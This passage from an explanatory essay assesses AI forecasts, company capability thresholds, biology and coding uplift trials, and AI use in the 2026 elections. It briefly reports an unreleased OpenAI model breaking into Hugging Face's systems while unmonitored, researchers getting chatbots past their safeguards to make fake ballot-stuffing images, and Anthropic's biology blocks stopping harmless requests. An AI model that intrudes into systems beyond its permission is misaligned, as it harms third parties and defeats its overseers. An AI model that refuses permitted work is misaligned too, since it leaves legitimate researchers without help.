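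Kokotajlo told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He has suggested that governments and parties may have been slower to use the technology than he feared. He has also said that he extrapolated from 2021, when many technology companies moderated political speech in ways that annoyed the right, and expected the right to build separate platforms in response. Instead, the companies moderated less, some moved towards Donald Trump, and Elon Musk bought Twitter. Collier adds that people rarely change their core political beliefs, and that developers have found it hard to give a model a partisan slant without making it obvious.

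None of these explanations is about what AI can do, and Kokotajlo still thinks the techniques he described are technically possible. So this part of the essay is one of the clearest cases of a forecast that got the capability right but the route and response wrong. The case is less certain than it looks, because the people who run networks of fake accounts don't publish their results, and Kokotajlo thinks the effect could be anywhere from negligible to as large as he predicted. The interview also took place before the 2026 American midterm elections, in which campaigns spent heavily on AI-made advertisements.

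He underestimated uptake, though. He said he had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and that the number was already in the billions. Collier suggested that people who expect fast AI progress tend to overestimate how quickly things happen in the physical world. He accepted this about chip factories but rejected it as a general description of his mistakes.

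Kokotajlo was judging his own work in a friendly interview, so his assessment calls for some caution. Scott Alexander, who also praised the forecasts, is not disinterested either, because he helped write Kokotajlo's next scenario. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander wrote that Kokotajlo had got everything right except propaganda, the date of the Diplomacy result, and the date of American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came in 2022 rather than 2024.

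The essay has a rough baseline, which most of the older surveys lacked. Thane (2025) started a discussion by asking how surprising the essay had been to well-informed people, and Kokotajlo recalled there that acquaintances at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him in 2021 that it seemed about right. If so, the technical forecast was impressive to outsiders but fairly ordinary to the people building the systems. They apparently did not warn him that its forecast about propaganda was implausible.

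### "AI 2027" and the size of the lead

Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027* in April 2025. In this scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its programming and then its research, and has a superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. The scenario gives figures for specific dates so that people could check it as those dates passed.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives the first results, comparing the real pace of change in each quantity with the pace in the scenario. In February 2026, it put the overall pace at about 65 percent of the scenario's. Revenue at the top-earning company was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion a year against a forecast of $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software problems, were well behind. The scenario forecast a rise from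 72 to 85 percent by the middle of 2025, but scores reached 74.5 percent.

*AI 2027* has the final climb to superintelligence starting at the beginning of 2027, about 21 months after publication, and finishing about 12 months later. At 65 percent of the forecast pace, the start moves from 21 months after publication to 32, and the finish from 33 months to 51, which puts the climb between late 2027 and the middle of 2029. The graders then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

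The 65 percent figure depends on the averaging method. The graders combined the predictions within each category and then combined the categories, so that the seven predictions about computing power would not count so heavily. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives 75 percent. On one important measure, the length of coding task that an AI can complete, the pace was 104 percent using the model behind the scenario, or 66 percent using the graph published with it, which contained an error.

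In August 2026 the project raised its overall estimate to about 75 percent, with a range from 70 to 90. It had removed some older predictions and split one measure into two, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that progress had sped up.

A measure of pace only makes sense if events roughly follow the scenario, and several parts of the mechanism did not match. The authors had expected OpenBrain's competitors to be 3 to 9 months behind, but they found a gap of 0 to 2 months between the top American companies. One reader objected that even this was too simple, because the companies led in different areas and the graders had not said which one was ahead.

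A larger lead gives a company more time to check whether its AI is safe. A company that is nine months ahead could spend six months on this and still be first, but one with a one-month lead would fall behind after a few weeks of delay. In a close race, several companies also have similar capabilities at any given time, which makes it harder for one of them to gain a decisive advantage. Improvements spread quickly between companies that use similar designs and hire from one another, much as Hanson had argued in 2008.

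The mid-2026 forecasts about governments and the public were less accurate than those about coding. In the scenario, the Chinese state brings its AI companies together and makes computing power a national priority. By August the forecasters had seen little sign of this. They considered their forecast of public attention to AI their biggest error, though they wondered whether they had chosen a poor survey question to measure it. AI seems much more prominent in public life than a year earlier.

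AI 2027 did get some of the uptake right. It correctly predicted that the personal assistants of mid-2025 would look good in advertisements but "struggle to get widespread usage", while specialised coding agents changed programming out of public view. OpenAI's general agent had few regular users at first, while revenue from Anthropic's coding agent reached an annual rate of $500 million within months.

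### Open models and "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was "strikingly plausible" by 2027, that superintelligence would follow soon after, and that the American government would end up running the project to build it. A scorecard of eight of his main predictions, posted on a discussion forum two years later, listed three as on track, one as wrong, two as still open and two as too early to grade.

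Three of Aschenbrenner's predictions were on track when the scorecard appeared. AI models were outperforming college graduates on tests of office work, the combined growth of computing power and algorithms was close to his estimate, and investment had exceeded his forecast. His predictions of AI that does a researcher's job by 2027 and a formal government project by 2027 or 2028 were still open. Revenue was then below his rough projection of about $100 billion a year, but it has grown quickly since.

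Aschenbrenner wrongly expected open models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind as the leading companies kept their best ideas secret. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the best closed ones and cost a fraction as much. Some of their developers had found real improvements themselves. American companies also accused some of these developers of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. If the accusations are true, the prediction looks worse, because secrecy gives little protection when competitors can learn so much from the product.

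Much of Aschenbrenner's policy advice depends on this prediction. He wanted companies to guard their models and methods like state secrets, so that China could not obtain them and the American lead would last. If China can build or download something nearly as good within six months, better security preserves that lead for only about six months.

The person who graded the essay admits that this verdict depends on how one reads the essay. Aschenbrenner could have meant only that the very best models would stay closed, which is true. One commenter argued that open models were still far behind and that investors clearly believed the leading companies had an advantage. The reply was that investors may be paying for being first, which does not require the capability to stay scarce. That seems right, but the importance of a six-month lead depends on how fast AI is improving. Such a lead could be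 decisive if most of the danger comes within a few months, as Aschenbrenner expects.

### The forecasts sorted by claim

The table sorts these forecasts by the four claims. A dash means the forecaster made no prediction of that kind that can be scored here.

| Forecast | Capability | Route | Uptake | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 2008–2011 | Explosive self-improvement, not yet testable | Small team with modest hardware; wrong so far | – | – |
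| Sceptics, as Yudkowsky and Soares recall them | – | Sealed system with few users; wrong | – | Careful isolation by developers; wrong |
| Hinton, 2016 | Right for some images, early for the whole job | Replacement; hospitals mostly used AI as an aid | – | Fewer radiologists needed; wrong so far |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Mostly right, with some wrong details | Mass AI propaganda; apparently wrong | Chatbot use too low | Internet split by ideology; wrong |
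| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Right direction at 65 to 75 percent of the pace | Lead of 3 to 9 months; found 0 to 2 | Right about early agents, close on revenue | Chinese consolidation and public attention; behind |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | On track, with the main claim still open | Open models fade; wrong | Revenue behind in mid-2026 | Investment higher than forecast; government project open |

The forecasts were least accurate in the table's route column, where every forecaster misjudged who would have AI or what they would use it for. Their errors went in different directions. Yudkowsky, Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027* all predicted that capability would be more concentrated than it turned out to be, whereas Kokotajlo expected more people to put it to one particular harmful use than actually did.

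The table is a poor sample of AI forecasts. Its entries are famous, most come from people who expected AI to advance quickly, and some share an author. Mistakes are also easier to find in a long scenario than in a single sentence like Hinton's.

### The 2025 survey and the year of mathematics

Asking many people the same questions avoids some of these problems. At the start of 2025 the website AI Digest asked people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year, and 421 did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results. Most of the respondents with AI experience had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

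| Question about the end of 2025 | Kind of claim | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing software problems (SWE-bench Verified) | Capability | 88% | 80.9% |
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench, human experts = 1) | Capability | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | Capability | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer (OSWorld) | Capability | 60% | 72.6% |
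| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | Capability | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | Uptake | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | Response | 2% | About 0.6% |

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, which is evidence against the view that forecasters generally overrated the effects of AI. It was too low even though the respondents were probably more optimistic about AI progress than almost anyone. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion when the correct one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew by a factor of 4.8. Tripling the correct starting figure gives $19.2 billion, which is still far too low.

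Respondents' capability forecasts were good on average but missed in both directions. They overestimated the score on the coding test by seven points and underestimated the score on the security test by twenty. Some respondents thought that companies would avoid publishing high security-test scores for fear of alarming people, so their capability forecasts included a wrong prediction about how companies would respond.

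Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in several areas. These levels reflect what the models can do rather than how much harm they have caused. Respondents gave 60 percent for cybersecurity, 65 percent for acting autonomously, and 30 percent for helping people make biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 percent each time, though three questions are far too few to judge the respondents' accuracy. The weapons forecast was low mainly because respondents doubted that AI would help novices much, a mistake that experts also made when they forecast the results of laboratory tests. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI removed that category from its framework in April 2025.

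These forecasters overrated AI's importance only when predicting the public's response. The median respondent expected the share of Americans naming technology as the top problem to be three times what it was. Some expected job losses and safety fears to push that share above 5 percent.

Epoch AI's analysis quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's observation that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the pessimists predicted. Epoch AI thinks the survey largely supports this, with revenue as a possible exception. Patel's observation also describes the radiology case well. But his own forecasts changed sharply in 2026, and mathematics was a major reason.

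The survey's respondents were almost exactly right about mathematics in 2025. In 2026, AI systems improved at it much faster than many people, including Patel, expected. Earlier that year, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

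After Hinton's mistake about radiologists, many people became more skeptical of forecasts about what AI would soon be able to do. Anyone who was equally skeptical about mathematics at the start of 2026 would have been badly wrong by November. Most of the obstacles that protected radiologists don't exist in mathematics. A proof doesn't require a hospital to buy equipment or a patient to consent, and a computer can often check it. How much mathematicians' work will change is a separate question, which depends on how widely AI is adopted and how people respond to it.

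## Controlled trials of what AI adds to human ability

An AI system can prove a theorem by itself, but many of the harms that AI companies plan for require a person to turn the system's answers into something real, such as a weapon. Researchers can measure how much those answers help by giving AI to one group of people and not to another. Such trials are rare and slow, so companies mostly decide on safeguards without them. Their policies use *capability thresholds*, levels of tested ability that call for stronger safeguards.

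### Thresholds in three companies' policies

The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July 2026 and was still current in early December. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities, and sets a "High" and a "Critical" level for each. The table lists some of both companies' thresholds and the steps that would still have to follow before anyone was harmed. The wording of OpenAI's biology threshold comes from the analysis *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and that of its cybersecurity threshold from OpenAI's *Path to Astra*.

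| Threshold | What crossing it triggers | Steps still needed for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: significant help for people with basic technical training in making and using known chemical or biological weapons | Filters on questions and answers, exemptions for trusted users, a search for ways round the filters, protection against theft of the model | Someone wants to do it, gets past the filters, obtains materials and succeeds despite the authorities |
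| Anthropic: replacing the rare specialists a well-funded team would need for a new weapon | The same protections for more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detection | Such a team exists and relies on AI |
| OpenAI, High: meaningful help for novices in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools of 2021 | Safeguards before release | The same as in the first row |
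| OpenAI, Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Safeguards during development as well | Someone, or the model itself, attacks real systems before their owners repair them |
| Anthropic: AI that a company relies on heavily and that could sabotage its work | A published account of the system's abilities, tendencies and monitoring | The system pursues such an aim and nobody stops it in time |

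Most of these thresholds concern the capability claim and leave route, uptake and response open. The last concerns uptake, because it involves heavy reliance on an AI system. Anthropic accordingly calls these "capability or usage" thresholds.

Google DeepMind (2025) defines *critical capability levels* and applies some safeguards before a model reaches them. In April 2026 it added lower "tracked" levels. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter's analysis of the change, the tracked levels trigger an assessment and proportionate safeguards once a risk becomes significant.

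Companies mostly test whether a model has crossed a threshold by giving it questions and computer tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, lists tests of laboratory protocols, troubleshooting and virology, among others. But Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) also said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so took more subjective judgment than it would like.

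A threshold doesn't help if the company misjudges what the model can do. In the summer of 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had underestimated the model and so was not monitoring it. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting its framework, most of which dates from 2023. On September 1 it still used the existing levels to designate Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.

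Crossing a threshold now commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in the first version of the policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one careful company stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace.

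### Why companies don't wait for the route

A company can test a model's capability before release, but it usually learns who will misuse the model, and how, only afterwards. If safeguards take months to build, a company that waits to see how its model is misused will finish them too late. OpenAI gives a similar reason for publishing its framework in December 2023, well before any model came near the framework's thresholds.

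Luca Righetti, who helped run the biology trial described below, develops the argument in a post for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. A rigorous trial takes many weeks, while a company often has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop. The biology trial ended in August 2025 and its results came out in February 2026, so a company that waited for publication to start building filters would have lost half a year.

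Until early 2025, companies could use written tests to help rule out danger, because AI did worse on them than experts. Then OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Failing such a test had been fairly good evidence that a model was safe, but passing is much weaker evidence that it is dangerous, because it shows only that the model can answer the questions, which is the first of several steps toward harm.

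Safeguards adopted early also block some harmless work. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic reduced that model's biology blocks by about 85 percent because they were stopping too many harmless requests. It continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology. Righetti expects early use of safeguards to reduce this problem, because companies can refine them in response to complaints. The Anthropic case fits that view, but in the meantime many biologists went without help they should have had.

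### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran the largest published trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The trial recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of this kind of laboratory work. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the usual filters on dangerous questions.

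For eight weeks from late June 2025, the participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, in a fully equipped laboratory. They had goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. Staff who did not know which group a sample came from judged whether it passed. Three of the five tasks formed a core series, a simplified version with low-risk materials of how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence.

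Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The table combines these figures with the rates for single tasks from *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site's plain-language summary.

| Task | Success with AI | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
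| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. If AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the success rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the change. The researchers had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. An effect that large now looks unlikely, because 40 percent of the AI group would have been 31 people, and only four finished.

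The results for individual tasks are more favourable to AI. The strongest was for growing cells, where a gap this large in AI's favour would occur by chance about 6 percent of the time if AI made no difference. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80 percent succeeded at this task with AI and 63 percent without, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one result like this could be luck. The AI group also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

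Hong and colleagues then divided the work into 22 steps and found that a larger share of the AI group completed 21 of them. Because so few people had finished the core tasks, they also combined all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. These results suggest that AI probably helped a little and that a very large benefit is unlikely.

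Active Site thinks luck may explain why the result for the whole sequence looks worse for AI than the results for single tasks. Finishing required success at all three core tasks, and so few people managed it that one or two lucky ones could swing the result. Multiplying the rates in the table, as if the tasks were independent, gives 2.0 percent with AI and 1.2 percent without, well below the actual rates. The tasks were linked because some people were evidently good at all of them, and nobody could try to produce the virus before succeeding with the cells. An analyst who measured the tasks separately and multiplied the rates would have underestimated how many novices could do all three, and would have predicted a clear advantage for AI that did not appear.

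### Why AI did not help more

Tacit knowledge, the skill people acquire by practice, explains some of this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show how to do the work by hand. However, more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, a task that was supposed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. AI also seemed to help most with that task.

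The models often suggested incorrect sequences and materials for DNA assembly, so although people with AI ordered supplies sooner, they did not order the right ones more often. High scores on written tests had made the models look more capable at this task than they were. The trial therefore only partly fits the pattern of a correct capability forecast with a wrong mechanism, because the models lacked part of the capability.

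Participants may also have used AI badly. The models could have commented on photographs of cells or equipment, but 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, even though all participants had four hours of training in using AI. But people who used AI more did not do better at growing cells, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

As the weeks passed, people with AI thought it was helping them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Anyone who surveyed only the second group would have overestimated what AI adds.

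### What forecasters expected

Before anyone knew the results, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that the median forecast was that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks.

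Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8 percent success without AI and 16 percent with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30 and 40 percent, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. Most of their error came from overestimating how well novices would do without AI, rather than from misjudging how much AI would help. Their medians imply that AI would make success about 1.3 times as likely, close to what the researchers later estimated from all the tasks together. The superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double the chance of success.

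The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause an outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the results. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it.

Parry and colleagues then asked how a different result would change the estimated risk. If a repeat with newer models found that 25 percent of participants succeeded with AI and 5 percent without, the median estimate would be 0.7 percent, compared with 0.3 percent if AI again made little difference. A fivefold increase in the laboratory success rate would therefore roughly double the estimated risk. If half of the AI group succeeded, the estimate would be 1.3 percent.

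These answers lie close to a straight line, with the risk rising by 0.02 percentage points for each extra point of success between success rates of 5 and 25 percent. Extending the line down to zero success leaves a risk of 0.2 percent, two-thirds of the 0.3 percent forecast at a 5 percent success rate. This rough calculation suggests the forecasters thought most of the existing risk came from sources other than novices, such as laboratory accidents, governments or people who already have the skill. That would explain why a surprising result about novices changed their forecasts so little.

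The estimates are too imprecise to support much more than that. In the first survey, the same people expected 27 percent of the AI group to succeed, yet put the risk at 0.3 percent, not 0.7. The imagined result gave the AI group a bigger advantage over the internet group, which may explain some of the difference. People may also assign probabilities well below 1 percent not very consistently.

### A computer-based trial with the opposite result

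Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that AI helped novices a great deal with biology problems solved at a computer. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between AI and the internet alone. Another 47 with science backgrounds and some programming experience worked on longer tasks, usually one each. Participants could use several models and had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks.

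AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. At 5 percent accuracy the odds are 5 to 95, and multiplying them by 4.16 gives odds that correspond to about 18 percent accuracy. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, which is still a large effect.

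On a test of practical virology questions, novices scored 28 percent with AI and 5 percent without it. Experts scored 22 percent without AI, though they had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models often did better alone than with a novice. AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, but the researchers had already given every participant the key scientific paper, which left AI less to contribute.

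About 90 percent of the participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This measure is weak because it counts people who just didn't mention a problem, but it suggests that the safeguards of early and mid-2025 did not obstruct novices much.

The two trials' results can both be right because they measured different things. Answering a question correctly completes one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, but someone in a laboratory must also keep cells alive, notice mistakes and repeat failed steps. Suppose a novice must both know the right procedure and carry it out. If AI raises the chance of knowing it from 40 to 80 percent and leaves the chance of carrying it out at 10 percent, overall success rises from 4 to 8 percent. A trial would need roughly 550 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference, and Active Site's trial had fewer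 than 80 in each.

In that example, AI doubles the number of people who succeed, but a trial of Active Site's size would probably miss the effect. A company would see a huge effect if it looked only at the written test and none if it looked only at the laboratory trial.

### Software developers

In July 2025, METR published a trial in which Joel Becker and colleagues found a similar gap between test scores and results in software. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. The models the programmers mostly used could fix more than 60 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, the standard coding test, but the programmers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI.

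The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. On a task that takes an hour without AI, they would have expected to need 46 minutes, needed 71, and believed afterwards that they had saved 12. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted time savings of nearly 40 percent, so experts overestimated the effect of AI here, as they did in biology.

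The programmers in the trial had knowledge of their projects that the models lacked, and they spent time checking and correcting the models' suggestions. Someone new to a project might have gained more from AI. METR did not claim that AI slows down programmers in general, although many people drew that conclusion.

The result soon went out of date. METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that programmers from the first trial were now about 18 percent faster with AI, while new recruits were about 4 percent faster. Both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect, and METR thought they were probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30 and 50 percent said they had held back tasks to avoid having to do them without it. The trial was therefore likely to be missing the tasks that AI would have sped up most.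 Jackson and colleagues had warned that baselines without AI would become scarce as people adopted it, and in programming this took about a year.

Test scores remained a poor guide to the quality of finished work, however. In March 2026 METR reported that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written fixes they reviewed, all of which had passed the SWE-bench tests. A fix can pass every automatic test and still be badly written or break something the tests don't cover.

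### Trained people and newer models

Active Site's result may be going out of date in the same way. Its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. Newer models make fewer mistakes, and people have had more practice with them. But laboratory work also depends on manual skill and equipment, which better models do not directly improve, so the gap may close more slowly than it did in programming.

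Nobody seems to have published a full repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After learning the first result, the median forecaster expected 7 percent of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11 percent in 2030. These forecasts look like cautious extrapolations from a single result, and forecasters have often underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a newer kind of test, in which the model had to carry out parts of a laboratory workflow on its own. A novice's lack of skill can't affect the result of this test, but the laboratory was simulated, so the test also leaves out the difficulties that caused most of Active Site's participants to fail.

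Novices may also be the wrong people to study, because someone with training can ask better questions and notice when an answer is wrong. OpenAI tested this in 2024 by having 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students plan parts of a biological attack on paper. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant.

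Later trials with trained people found bigger effects. Anthropic reported in 2025 that biologists with doctorates scored about twice as high on a written virology task with Claude Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. In a 2026 trial with 33 such biologists, reported with Claude Mythos Preview, average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 without, although no plan was judged fully workable. All of these trials were written exercises. A laboratory trial with trained people would be much more informative, but there does not seem to be one. Righetti thinks such trials will be considerably harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

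One reason to study novices anyway is that there are so many of them. The United States has roughly 300 million people without training in biology and 200,000 biologists with doctorates, a ratio of 1,500 to one. If the wish to cause a mass killing were equally rare in both groups, a biologist who tried would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice for the two groups to pose the same total risk. That is quite possible when nearly every novice fails. Aum Shinrikyo's biological attacks failed even though the group had trained scientists, while the FBI's suspect in the 2001 anthrax attacks was a specialist.

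In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. One announcement can't establish whether scientists or novices are more dangerous, but it is a reason not to treat a trial of novices as a test of the whole threat. Anthropic's policy has separate thresholds for people with basic training and for well-funded teams with recent doctorates, and the Active Site result is direct evidence only about the first group.

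Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still predict anything. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which he considers comparable to the cost of developing a leading set of written biology questions. Between trials, a company would release models on the evidence it had, then tighten the safeguards if the next trial went badly. He accepts that this works only if the company can still change the safeguards after release, which is impossible once people have downloaded the model. The best open models trail the best closed ones by only months, so open models at least as capable as those in the Active Site trial are probably available now, and their users can remove the safeguards.

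## How AI is used and misused in practice

Forecasts about route and uptake are predictions of what individuals, political campaigns, criminals and companies will choose to do with AI. The best check on these forecasts is what people have done with AI in ordinary life, because in a trial researchers make those choices for them.

### Elections

Commentators expected the 2024 American presidential election to be the "first AI election". According to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), experts warned that AI could flood voters with invented evidence of fraud and with deepfakes (realistic fake recordings of real people). Intelligence officials released reports on foreign operations that were already experimenting with AI. The American Prospect (2026) reports that election officials and AI developers prepared for an "AI apocalypse" that never came. A well-known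 fake phone message in President Joe Biden's voice, which told people in New Hampshire to save their votes for November instead of voting in the primary, had little effect.

Some politicians used AI openly that year. NPR (2024) described an Indonesian party's AI-generated video in which the dictator Suharto, who died in 2008, introduced himself and endorsed the party's candidates. American campaigns were more cautious, partly because they feared a backlash.

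By 2026 they had lost much of that caution. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, kept a list of ads made at least partly with AI. The table combines its figures from May's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and September's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) with later ones from *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026).

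| Count in 2026 | AI ads found | Spending on them | Ads without an AI label | Ads from the Republican side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 52% | 70% |
| Early September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 69% | 80% |
| To October 11 | 220 | Over $137 million | Over 70% | 81% |

After the election, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) put the total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure. The multiple is so large mainly because the recorded spending in 2024 was less than $50,000. In May, AI ads made up only about 1 percent of total ad spending, which was approaching $2 billion.

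The list is certainly incomplete. The group found ads by following news reports, searching for AI labels and watching for artificial-looking images. These methods are most likely to miss unlabelled ads that look real, so the true share of ads without a label is probably higher than the table shows.

Many of the uses were mundane. Some campaigns used AI instead of stock footage, for instance to show a handshake. Republican staff told Axios, in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026), that AI ads were cheaper and easier to make. The party's Senate campaign committee also used AI to analyse data and find small donors.

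Other ads use invented footage of real people. In March the same committee published an ad in which an AI-made James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, reads aloud from his posts on X. PolitiFact reported that the posts were real. The ad disclosed its use of AI in small, faint type, and Hany Farid, an expert on digital fakes quoted by KEYT, didn't notice the label when he first watched it. He thinks such an ad can reasonably count as deceptive even if the words are genuine, because hearing a candidate say them has a different effect from reading them. Talarico's opponent, Ken Paxton, went further with an ad in which a fake Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives a speech about God and gender that the real Talarico never gave.

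An ad without an AI label doesn't necessarily deceive anyone. Spencer Pratt, who ran for mayor of Los Angeles, published AI videos without labels. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* explains that California law requires a label only if the video is meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters. By June, more than 30 states had some law on AI in political ads, most commonly one requiring labels on deepfakes, according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). The Talarico ad suggests that a label may do little if viewers can easily overlook it.

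Hostile foreign operatives did use AI as the experts had warned. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian effort to place almost 100 fabricated stories, under the names of seven invented reporters, in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some legitimate outlets published them before OpenAI detected the operation. Commercial chatbots' safeguards were also patchy. Researchers who tested the chatbots before the midterms got several to make realistic pictures of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

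The warnings were therefore right about the capability and partly right about how it would be used. They gave too little attention to domestic campaigns, although Kokotajlo's 2021 story included campaigns among its propagandists. Campaigns may seem to be bigger users than foreign operatives only because they buy advertising in public, while foreign operatives try to hide.

The effect on voters is harder to judge. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports that Republican strategists, after heavy losses, thought campaigns were still learning to use AI. Talarico was one of the most deepfaked candidates and won his race. That is evidence against a very large effect, but he might have won by more without the fakes. Finding a small effect would require comparing similar voters who did and didn't see the fakes.

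Fakes can also do harm without changing a vote. The legal scholar Nathaniel Persily told Axios, in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026), that he worried less about people believing fakes than about dishonest people dismissing real recordings as fake. A count of AI-made ads would not include those dismissals.

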